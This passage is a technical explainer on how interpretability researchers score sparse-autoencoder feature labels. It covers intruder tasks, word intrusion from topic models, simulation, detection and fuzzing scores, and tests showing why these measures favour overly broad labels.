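Suppose a feature is meaningless, so its activating texts are no different from randomly chosen texts. In a question with four of these texts and one intruder, all five are effectively random, and any rater will find the intruder one time in five on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators reported a pattern in about a third of their verdicts on random sets. On an intruder task built from such sets, they would have scored about 20%, however convincing the patterns seemed. A vague description such as "text that conveys information" can't raise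 the score, because it fits all five texts.

### Word intrusion in topic models

The task comes from research on topic models, statistical models that find recurring themes in a collection of documents. A topic assigns a probability to each word in the vocabulary, and readers usually see only the most probable words. Researchers used to compare topic models by how well the models predicted documents held back from training, and typically assumed the topics were meaningful. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption with human participants.

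Each question showed the five most probable words of a topic and an intruder, a random word that was improbable in this topic but probable in another. The intruder had to be probable in another topic so that it wouldn't stand out just because it was rare. For example, most people readily pick out "apple" from "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". Eight online workers judged each topic, and its score was the share of them who found the intruder. Guessing would be right one time in six.

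The experiment tested three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics, trained on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model generally predicted the held-back documents best, but people were worst at spotting the intruders in its topics. Models that predicted better tended to get lower intruder scores, so good prediction was not evidence that readers could make sense of a model's topics.

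Chang and colleagues point out that a correlated model's low scores may be partly due to harder intruders, because the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one being judged. A single odd word can also ruin a topic's score. The top words of one *New York Times* topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" over the real intruder, so the topic scored at most one in eight, although its other four words clearly belong together.

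The opposite error also occurs, when people find the outsider even though the rest don't form a consistent group. Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, describe a topic with the top words "canada", "canadian", "north", "ontario" and "http". It got a perfect score against the intruder "shipping", even though "http" has little to do with Canada. They therefore asked workers to choose two words that didn't belong, and measured how widely the choices spread over the topic's own five words. If many workers choose the same one, it probably doesn't fit. Across 185 topics, this measure had almost no correlation with the ordinary intruder score (0.09). It also has a weakness, because choices will spread just as widely if the five words have nothing in common.

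### Four texts and one intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to SAE features. They wanted to judge features without relying on labels, because a label's low score may be the fault of the feature, the explainer or the scorer. They used SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each question is built in four steps:

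1. The researchers divide the feature's range of activation strengths into ten groups, called deciles. They pick one decile and draw four texts of 32 tokens from it.
2. They draw the intruder from texts that activate other features but not this one.
3. They mark the tokens on which the feature is active in the four activating texts. In the intruder, they mark about the same number of tokens at random.
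4. The rater reads the five texts as a numbered list and names the intruder.

A feature's score is the rater's accuracy averaged over the deciles, and guessing would give 20%.

Paulo and Belrose did the human rating themselves and gave the same task to several language models. Human raters, unlike the models, could remember a feature from earlier questions, so Paulo and Belrose shuffled the questions to avoid long runs of the same feature. They also hid the decile from the human raters.

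A later version of the paper, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 and changed three of the main figures.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Features that people rated | 56 | 105 |
| Average human accuracy | 65% | 64% |
| Human accuracy on the highest deciles | 78% | 78% |
| Features scoring above 80% | one third | one third |
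| Features scoring below 30% | one in seven | one in seven |
| Correlation between two human raters | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Correlation between human scores and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The average barely changed when the number of features nearly doubled, which is reassuring. But the shares above 80% and below 30% are identical in both versions of the paper, and one table caption in the later version still gives the old count of 56, so Paulo and Belrose may not have updated every figure.

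An average of 64% is far above chance, so most of these features have activating texts that a person can recognize as a group. The scores of individual features are much less certain, because people answered only 10 to 20 questions on each. If a rater's true accuracy on a feature is 65%, the 95% margin of error with 15 questions is about 24 percentage points. The shares of features scoring above 80% and below 30% are therefore rough.

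### Agreement between raters

The correlation of 0.87 between the two human raters is surprisingly high, given that it comes from 40 features with only three to five questions each. If the true accuracies were spread evenly between 20% and 100%, and the raters answered different sets of four questions, chance would limit the expected correlation to about 0.53, even for equally skilled raters. The correlation is probably higher because both raters answered the same questions and so found the same ones easy.

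Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. People usually scored higher than the models, which Paulo and Belrose take as a good sign that the models weren't relying on convoluted patterns people cannot see. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 27% right, so the task needs a capable rater.

These correlations compare only how often each rater was right on a feature, so raters who use different cues can still agree perfectly. Both human raters also knew how they had constructed the intruders. Someone new to the task might do worse or use different cues.

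The human intruder scores correlated at only 0.48 with the usual label scores in the conference version, but at 0.77 with a variant in which the scorer sees marked tokens and judges whether the marks are correct. The intruder task also shows marked tokens, which may explain the closer match. A high intruder score doesn't guarantee that an explainer will find a good label.

### One group of texts against three intruders

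In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose called a feature interpretable if a person could intuitively understand its meaning and use that understanding to tell activating texts from non-activating ones. The conference version requires only that the person can tell the two kinds of text apart. That definition is closer to what the task measures, since a rater can pick out the intruder with a very incomplete idea of what the other four texts share.

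The invented feature that is active on quotations from court judgments shows how this can happen. Suppose these are the four activating texts:

- The court held that "no reasonable jury could have found for the tenant".
- On appeal, the judge wrote that "a bare promise binds nobody".
- The majority concluded that "the statute permits only one reading".
- The tribunal found that "the seller had ample notice of the defect".

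The first intruder is a forum post: "lol my bike chain came off again, third time this week". The second is a clause from a lease: "The tenant shall give the landlord thirty days' written notice." The third is a sentence from a newspaper report: "The minister told the committee that 'the scheme has met its targets'."

| What the rater notices | Forum post | Lease clause | Minister's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
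| Formal writing | Finds it | Guesses (20%) | Guesses (20%) |
| Formal writing with a quotation | Finds it | Finds it | Guesses (20%) |
| Quotation from a court judgment | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |

Each intruder tests only for the group's properties that it lacks. The forum post differs from the group in tone, punctuation and subject, so a rater who notices any one of these will find it. The description "formal writing" is enough to pick out the forum post but doesn't help with the lease. For the minister's statement, quotation marks don't help either, so the main difference left is the court.

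The effect on a feature's score is easy to calculate. Suppose a rater relies on one property that all four activating texts have. If the intruder lacks it, the rater is right. If the intruder has it too, the rater guesses. When the property fits a share f of the intruders,

expected accuracy = (1 − f) + f/5 = 1 − 0.8f

In the earlier example, "formal writing" fit four of ten random texts, so f = 0.4. The expected accuracy is then 68%, slightly above the human average in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, even though the rater never noticed that the texts mention courts. If every intruder were as formal as the lease, f would be 1 and the accuracy would drop to 20%.

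Paulo and Belrose may not have relied on such broad cues, but their scores can't rule it out. A property that fits a quarter of the intruders could produce a score of 80%, and one that fits about 6% could produce 95%. Because most features are active so rarely, a label naming either property would still have very low precision.

Most of the intruders are probably about as easy to reject as random negatives. An intruder must activate some other feature, but this requirement excludes almost nothing. The SAEs in the human experiment allow 32 features to be active at each token, so nearly any text activates many features.

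### A judge that relied on one simple cue

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of a judge's success came from a single cue. They applied the same task to 141 features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Stretches of protein replaced the texts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. It found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 questions, while a simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked found it in 36.3%.

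In 150 questions, the amino acid marked most often in the intruder happened to be the same as in the other four protein stretches. The judge got 15.3% of these questions right, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% on other questions about the same features.

Jedryszek and Crook don't dismiss the cue, since a feature can really respond to one amino acid. But their judge's success was little evidence that it had recognized the surrounding structure or function. For studies that need such evidence, they recommend intruders matched on amino acid. They prompted the judge to start with the amino acid, which probably strengthened the effect, and they had no human raters for comparison. Their figures may not carry over to text, but the same check would work there. A researcher could match intruders to the activating texts on register or topic and see how far the scores fall.

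The positions of the marks can also reveal the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook centred each activating stretch on the point where the feature was most active. When they placed the intruder's marks at random, a rule that used only the positions of the marks found the intruder 80.4% of the time. They fixed this by copying the pattern of marks from another of the feature's activating stretches, after which the same rule found the intruder 20.4% of the time.

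Paulo and Belrose also mark random tokens in the intruder. How much these marks help a rater spot the intruder depends on where the real marks tend to fall in the activating texts. Even if those texts aren't centred on the marks, features are sometimes active on several adjacent tokens, and scattered marks would look different. Copying real patterns of marks into the intruders would be an easy way to remove this cue from text experiments too.

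Low scores also need checking, because the judge may have caused them. When Jedryszek and Crook limited the judge's answer to 16 tokens, it got 17% right on 20 control features that respond to known amino acids. With 512 tokens, it got 97% right.

### Making the outsider more similar

Paulo and Belrose tried a harder kind of intruder: all five texts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. Llama 3.1 70B did best when four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, but it still got only 51% right. With four weakly activating texts and a strongly activating intruder, it got about 13%, below the 20% expected by chance. The model may have chosen a weaker text because the strong one looked like the clearest member of the group. These questions test whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. They can't show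 whether a label is too broad, because the intruders also activate the feature.

Topic-model researchers have made a similar change to word intrusion. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) used topics from philosophy-of-science journals and chose intruders about as common as the topic's own words. They conclude that in a specialized field, the intruder's similarity in meaning to those words also needs attention. They added a second task in which philosophy students saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two. The two-topic sets had four words from each of two topics that were especially easy to confuse.

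The same idea would work for features without labels. A researcher could mix the activating texts of two similar features and ask raters whether they see one group or two. If raters can't separate them, a label written from one group's texts alone is likely to fit the other group too. To test a particular label, the rater has to see it, as in two-choice tests that pair an activating text with a near miss.

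## Five labels for one "formal writing" feature

The intruder task doesn't use labels, but researchers usually want them. A feature's label depends partly on which activating texts the explainer reads. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much this and other choices matter by labelling the same features repeatedly and scoring each label in four ways. One of their examples is feature 13746, whose labels all relate to formal or technical writing but have nothing more specific in common.

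### Five draws from one corpus

The feature belongs to an SAE with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million parameters. The researchers took 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. For each feature, they made a pool of the 100 snippets that activated it most strongly and drew ten of them at random, five times over. Google's model Gemini Flash wrote a label from each draw and also served as the scorer. The four scores are:

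- **Simulation:** the scorer uses the label to predict how active the feature is, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations (0 is chance).
- **Detection:** the scorer uses the label to sort ten activating texts from ten random negatives (0.5 is chance).
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones the label describes (0.5 is chance).
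- **Purity:** the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the score is high if the clearest texts also activate the feature most strongly.

| Draw | Label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" | −0.316 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.778 |
| 1 | "Formal or technical documents, including scientific paper abstracts, legal" (cut off in the paper) | 0.401 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
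| 2 | "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums" | 0.707 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.556 |
| 3 | "Formal or technical documents, such as academic papers" | 0.451 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.476 |
| 4 | "Technical discussions, problem-solving, or academic content" | −0.155 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.276 |

The five labels' simulation scores vary by more than a full point, while their detection scores stay between 0.50 and 0.65, not far above chance. With ten texts of each kind, that detection range is only 10 to 13 correct verdicts out of 20.

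A detection score of 0.60 also doesn't show what is wrong with a label. A scorer gets 0.60 if it accepts all ten activating texts and eight of the random ones, which suggests that the label is far too broad. It also gets 0.60 if it accepts only two activating texts and no random ones, which suggests that the label is too narrow or the scorer is very strict. The low score isn't specific to this feature either, since detection averaged between 0.61 and 0.63 over all the Pythia features in every draw of this experiment.

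### How similar the five labels are

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how close the five labels were in meaning by turning each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The average cosine similarity was 0.883 out of a maximum of 1, but unrelated labels also score high on this scale. In Apertus-8B, the study's second model, the explainer read texts from four different corpora and gave one feature labels about headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly code. The researchers saw no obvious common concept in those labels, yet their similarity was 0.814.

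Across the Pythia features, labels from different draws had an average similarity of 0.892, so the labels for feature 13746 are slightly less alike than usual. They also differ on what the feature responds to. Someone looking for new examples would search academic papers given the first label and forums given the third. "Formal or technical documents" is loose enough to cover much of both.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a label is specific, since an explainer that wrote "text that conveys information" after every draw would get a similarity of 1.

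Alternatively, the feature may really be broad. If it is active on most formal and technical prose, then "Formal or technical documents" is a correct label. Deciding this would require formal texts that don't activate the feature, and the five draws contain none.

### Unstable scores for a more definite label

Feature 2208 in the same SAE is a good reason not to blame the swings in simulation scores on vague labels. Its five labels are far more definite and nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.964. Three of the five are exactly "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", yet their simulation scores are 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008.

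| Simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 13746 (formal or technical writing) | −0.316 | 0.401 | 0.707 | 0.451 | −0.155 |
| Feature 2208 (algebra) | 0.251 | 0.729 | 0.498 | −0.008 | −0.177 |
| Average of all Pythia features | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Average of all Apertus features | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

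The averages also change from draw to draw. An uninformative label should score about zero, so poor labels can't easily explain an average of −0.124 over more than 200 features. The two models' averages also rise and fall together, although the models have different features. Something about each draw probably raised or lowered scores in general, and van der Ben and colleagues also attribute the changes to the texts used for scoring, not to changes in the labels. When they kept the texts fixed and only paraphrased the labels, simulation scores were much more stable.

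The shared movement explains only part of these ranges. Subtracting each draw's average shrinks the range for feature 2208 from 0.91 to 0.55, but for feature 13746 only from 1.02 to 0.89. Vague labels may make scores less stable, but two features picked as illustrations aren't enough evidence to establish that.

Some of the remaining variation may be noise. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a prediction for every token, but they print a prompt for one number per text. If a score came from 20 texts, as in detection, a useless label would produce a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in 20.

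An unstable score is therefore a reason to repeat the scoring with other texts, but it is weak evidence that the label is vague. A stable score doesn't show that the label is specific either, because a label that fits everything would score 0.5 on detection every time.

### How vague labels get written

The explainer's prompt in this study calls for a specific and concise description, but also for "the common pattern across all examples". These requirements conflict when one of the ten texts doesn't fit with the others. If nine are forum questions about software and the tenth is a paper abstract, "questions about software" fails on the tenth, while "technical discussions, problem-solving, or academic content" covers them all. The prompt also includes an instruction to say when a pattern is unclear, but none of the five labels for feature 13746 includes such a statement.

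Samples that mix strong and weak activations can also lead to broad labels. Suppose the invented feature for quotations from court judgments is also weakly active on a few leases. An explainer that reads only the texts with the strongest activations will probably never see a lease, but one that reads texts from the whole range may choose "formal writing" to cover the leases too. Van der Ben and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that samples spread over the activation range can yield overly broad labels. They also mention that showing the explainer more examples raises scores slightly, perhaps only because the labels become more general.

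In its 2024 experiments, EleutherAI found that showing only the texts with the strongest activations produced narrow labels that failed on weaker activations, and that labels written from the whole range scored better. But using the whole range can also make labels too broad, and the usual scores may favor broad labels because simulation and detection are biased toward recall.

In the same experiments, extra reasoning also tended to produce vague labels. EleutherAI had its explainer, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, list interesting tokens, describe general features the texts shared, and note which words the feature promotes as the next token before writing a label. The explainer tended to "overthink" and focus on irrelevant details. Adding other information, such as the strength of each activation, didn't improve scores much either. EleutherAI suspected that the model's size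 and its compression to save memory might be the cause, so the result may not hold for current explainers.

More information did sometimes help. One feature in a small model was active on assorted function words and punctuation, and the explainer at first found nothing in common among the preceding tokens. The list of words that the feature promotes included "her", "she" and "herself", from which the explainer inferred that the feature concerns female pronouns. A label based only on the activating tokens would almost certainly have been vague.

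### Checking labels by hand

How common are labels that are too broad? Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a post on automating interpretability with agents, checked the labels of the first 50 features in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B. The labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. They compared each label with one written by a person and judged 19 of the 50 (38%) to have failed:

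- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was better described by what it makes the model predict next.
- Three were unclear or too long.
- Two were factually wrong.

At most seven of the 50 labels (14%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 26%) therefore failed because they were too broad. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute both overly broad and overly narrow labels to explainers that are given the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but no negative cases. They report that weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, look much noisier.

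They also had interpretability researchers write careful labels for 27 features. The researchers could test their own prompts and steer the model. Their labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications that made the researchers' labels more accurate also caused the scorer to make mistakes. If so, an explainer tuned to the score will learn to omit those qualifications. But broad wording did not guarantee a high score. The label "function words in narrative text" got only 39% on detection.

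*SAEVerbalizer* reports a larger inspection with worse results. It covered 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. It found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the strongest activating texts for 155 of the features (77.5%). Of the other 45 labels, 23 were judged accurate and 22 inaccurate.

The 155 features without a clear pattern still had labels, as did some of Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sets. The two inspections used different models, SAEs and criteria, so their failure rates aren't comparable, and 200 features from a single layer don't establish a general rate. In both cases, the team itself judged the labels.

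### Filtering out suspicious wording

*SAEVerbalizer* needed a large supply of good labels to train a model to write them. It used another model, Qwen3-30B, as a judge to filter the Neuronpedia labels in two stages. In the first stage, the judge reads a label with up to 12 activating texts, each with its most active token marked. It decides whether the label fits each text, and rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the marked tokens are and how specific the label is. A label passes if both ratings are at least 3 and it fits at least three quarters of the texts.

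The second stage uses up to eight of the texts and requires two ratings of at least 4 and a fit of at least seven in eight. Some test sets use a stricter standard that requires both ratings to be 5.

In the first stage, labels such as "sentence endings" or "words with subsequent context" can score at most 2 for specificity unless they also name a more concrete role that the marked tokens share. In the second, the judge's prompt requires it to be conservative about vague labels, such as "things" and "important words", and not to reward labels that describe only the topic of a whole sentence. "Formal or technical documents" contains none of these example words, but the judge might well reject it under the rule about topics.

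Rules about wording can also remove correct labels. If a feature is active at the end of every sentence, "sentence endings" is the right label, but the first stage would probably discard it. This does little harm when the aim is to collect clean training data, but it would bias an estimate of how many features have good labels.

The later evaluation, which scores the trained model, is more lenient. A judge compares each new label with the Neuronpedia one and counts them as agreeing even if one concept is a subset or superset of the other. By that rule, "feelings" would match a reference label such as "exhaustion and fatigue", so a model could produce less precise labels without lowering its score.

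The filter's main weakness is that it can pass a label that sounds precise but is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is short and concrete and fits every marked token the judge is shown, so it could get a 5 for specificity. The judge is shown only activating texts, so it never sees a "stop" where the feature is inactive.

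## Why activating texts and random negatives pass a broad label

EleutherAI took its "stop" example from Gao and colleagues, who describe a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Leo Gao discovered this neuron during OpenAI's 2023 labelling project. The project's credits also name him as the first to notice that its explanations were too broad. The label "stop" scored well for this neuron, although it also covers "bus stop" and "stop the car".

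OpenAI's scoring method used random texts as well as activating ones, but random texts hardly ever contain the word "stop".

### Simulation

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarizes OpenAI's method, which is called simulation. OpenAI's researchers run the model on 50,000 texts and show the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly to an explainer, which writes a label. Another model, the simulator, reads the label and a new text and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions are uninformative.

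A label's score depends heavily on which texts are used for scoring. A neuron is active so rarely that a small random sample may contain no activity to predict. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which no simple label can cover. OpenAI therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which, according to Huang and colleagues, uses five texts with the highest activations and five random ones.

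Suppose each of these ten texts has 32 tokens, the "don't stop" neuron is equally active on one "stop" in each of the top five, and none of the random five contains the word. A simulator with the label "stop" predicts activity on exactly those five tokens, so the correlation is 1. The correct label, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'", also scores 1. If one of the random texts mentioned a bus stop, the broad label would still score 0.91.

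Such a text is unlikely to turn up. If one random text in 1,000 contains "stop", the chance that at least one of five does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

Huang and colleagues make the same argument with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and a label that covers the years 2000 and 2001. If the two years are equally common, the label's precision is 0.5. But "2001" is rare in a large corpus, so a random sample will seldom include it, and the label will almost always get a perfect score.

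Over a whole corpus, the correlation formula would give the broad label a low score. When the feature and the word are both rare and the activations are about equally strong, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall. If one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", the broad label would get about √0.1, or 0.32.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting whether a feature is active matters more than predicting how strongly, since features are inactive on nearly all texts. Two of their scores, detection and fuzzing, therefore use only yes-or-no answers.

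In detection, the scorer reads the label and five shuffled texts, then marks each text 1 if it has the property in the label and 0 if it doesn't. EleutherAI's first version used 50 activating texts per feature, five from each decile of activation strength, and 20 random negatives. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each. The prompt includes worked examples, including one for the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The sample answer for that label accepts a text about a tackle and a guard, though neither is a tight end, which may make the scorer more lenient.

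In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. EleutherAI used 70 activating texts per feature. In 50 of them it marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and in the other 20 it marked about the same number of randomly chosen inactive tokens.

The label "stop" scores well in both detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer accepts every text with "don't stop" or "can't stop" and rejects nearly every random text. In fuzzing, one version of a sentence marks "stop" and another marks a different word, such as "please", so the scorer can tell which mark is right from the broad label alone. Fuzzing could show that the label is too broad only if a mark fell on a "stop" where the feature is inactive.

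EleutherAI reports that its scorer does well on correctly marked texts but "utterly fails" on wrongly marked ones. EleutherAI suspects the task was too hard for the model, so low fuzzing scores in that experiment are weak evidence against a label.

### Common words and rare words

Random negatives do expose some broad labels. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is mostly active on the word "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label got 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognize the right token. It got only 0.43 on detection, where the scorer rejected some activating texts and accepted non-activating ones that also contained linking verbs. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the label is specific about the token but too vague about the context.

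Another of their features is active on descriptions of food, often leftovers. A label written from its strongest activations described this pattern and scored 0.89 on detection. A label written from the whole activation range described tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". It scored 0.54, close to chance, because nearly every English sentence contains such words.

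"Stop" is just as uninformative about context as the label for "is", but the word is much rarer. If a label fits every activating text and a share r of random negatives, and the scorer makes no mistakes,

balanced accuracy = (1 + 1 − r) / 2 = 1 − r/2

| Share of random negatives that the label fits | Expected balanced accuracy | Chance that at least one of 20 negatives fits | Chance that at least one of 100 fits |
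|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.83 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.995 | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9995 | 2% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.2% | 1% |

If one random negative in 1,000 separates the two labels, "stop" scores 0.9995 on average and the correct label scores 1. Even with 100 random negatives, about nine tests in ten contain no such text. A scorer that misjudges one text in 100 would hide the difference.

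If every non-activating text contains "stop", the scorer accepts them all, and the same label's balanced accuracy is

(1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50

Paulo and colleagues explain why random negatives can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context. Most SAE features are active so rarely that the remaining texts are extremely varied, and a given word is unlikely to appear in many of them. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because the features become rarer and more specific.

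The test penalizes labels that are too narrow much more than labels that are too broad. Suppose half the activating texts contain "don't stop" and half contain "can't stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" then has a recall of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. That is 0.25 below a perfect score, compared with 0.0005 for the overly broad label "stop".

Rejecting every random negative is also weak evidence that a label is precise. If a scorer correctly rejects all 100, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). For a feature active on one text in 1,000, a label with perfect recall and a 3% false-alarm rate has a precision of about 3%. The test result is compatible with both that label and one with perfect precision.

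### An audit of high-scoring labels

OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the label accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. To check how reliable these scores were, Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these neurons at random and built two sets of sentences for each.

For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. They inspected the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. For recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

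The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another, labelled "years, specifically four-digit years", was active on "1959" but not on "2003". These labels fail in the same way as the label "stop", and random texts would seldom have revealed this.

The low recall shows that many of the labels were also too narrow. This is less surprising given that the original score used only the most strongly activating texts as its positive examples, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Weak activations are often hard to explain, so a stricter threshold might well have raised recall.

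They combined the two measures into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which averaged 0.56. Its correlation with OpenAI's scores was −0.1. OpenAI's scores for all 300 labels were between 0.8 and 1, so the correlation would probably be weak anyway. Still, within this group, a higher score from OpenAI was no reason to trust a label more.

Writing new texts from the label works because it can produce counterexamples, which are texts that fit a broad label but don't activate the feature. EleutherAI tried a similar test, in which a model writes ten texts from a label and the score is the number that activate the feature. Many of the 300 labels did not produce activating texts. The labels may have lacked necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

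The writer can also miss part of what a label covers. Given the label "stop", it might write only sentences with "don't stop", and the label would pass. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based only on generated inputs favour labels that are too specific, because the generated set never includes everything that fits a label. Huang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also searching a corpus for activating tokens.

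### Six animals and four labels

The "pets" neuron example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how different measures score the same errors. The six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

Write aᵢ = 1 if the neuron is active on picture i and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ = 1 if the label fits picture i and 0 if it doesn't. Then

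recall = Σaᵢcᵢ / Σaᵢ

precision = Σaᵢcᵢ / Σcᵢ

intersection over union = Σaᵢcᵢ / (Σaᵢ + Σcᵢ − Σaᵢcᵢ)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one. It reaches 1 only if the pictures that activate the neuron are exactly those that fit the label.

| Label | Pictures it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
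|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| "cat" | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| "pet" | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| "animal" | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Only IoU puts "pet" alone at the top.

Oikarinen and colleagues use the recall formula to show why asking raters about the most activating pictures measures only recall. The raters see two dogs and a cat, which are all both pets and animals, so the labels "pets" and "animals" tie, and more raters or more careful ones would not change that. The values of cᵢ for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo drop out of the formula because aᵢ is zero for them.

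Paulo and colleagues checked their automatic scores against human ratings of how well 81 labels described particular texts, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a full description of the activation. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. If the raters saw only activating texts, as the wording of the scale suggests, their ratings measured something close to recall, and a score's agreement with them is no evidence that it detects broad labels.

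*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which used crowdworkers to evaluate descriptions of image neurons, warns that non-experts may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

In the toy example, the measures show that "animal" is too broad only because the last three pictures, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, are of animals that aren't pets. Similarly, a text about a bus stop contains "stop" without "don't". If the last three pictures had been of a bridge, a lorry and a teapot, "animal" would have fit exactly the same pictures as "pet" and scored 1 on all three measures.

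### The Extra Labels Test

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the comparison of "pet" and "animal" into a general test of measures. They start with a correct label, written as a list with a one for each input it fits and a zero for each input it doesn't. They then change zeros to ones at random until the label fits about twice as many inputs. If the original label matched the neuron perfectly, the new one has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, the same as "animal".

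A good measure should give the padded label a lower score. The researchers count any drop of more than 0.001 as lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Missing Labels Test instead removes half of the label's 1s at random, which makes the label too narrow, like "dog". A measure passes if its score drops for more than 90% of neurons on both tests.

The tests used simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly and real units from image and language models. The real units included neurons from hidden and final layers, as well as linear probes, which are directions trained to detect a known concept. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

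| Measure | Extra Labels Test | Missing Labels Test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 98.7% | No |
| Precision | 99.8% | 45.7% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7% | 98.7% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 60.3% | 87.8% | No |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.9% | 99.4% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.3% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 99.5% | 95.6% | Yes |
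| F1 score | 99.8% | 93.7% | Yes |
| IoU | 99.8% | 93.6% | Yes |

Of the 18 measures, only those in the last five rows passed. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two lists of numbers. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes precision across all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. Plain accuracy and AUC, another common measure for classifiers, failed the Extra Labels Test. Results for two of the 18 were inconclusive.

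Balanced accuracy fails the test because of rare features. If a feature is perfectly labelled and active on a share f of inputs, broadening the label to cover twice as many inputs lowers balanced accuracy by f / (2 − 2f). This fall reaches the test's threshold of 0.001 only if the feature is active on at least about one input in 500. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the feature is.

Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Every measure except recall passed the Extra Labels Test on neurons active on more than 10% of inputs. On neurons that were active less often, the measures that failed gave the correct label and the padded one almost the same score.

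The errors of real broad labels aren't random. "Animal" wrongly covers bears, but not bridges or teapots. So the researchers repeated the test with real broader categories in place of the random additions, and the results were essentially the same.

### Why top-and-random sampling fails

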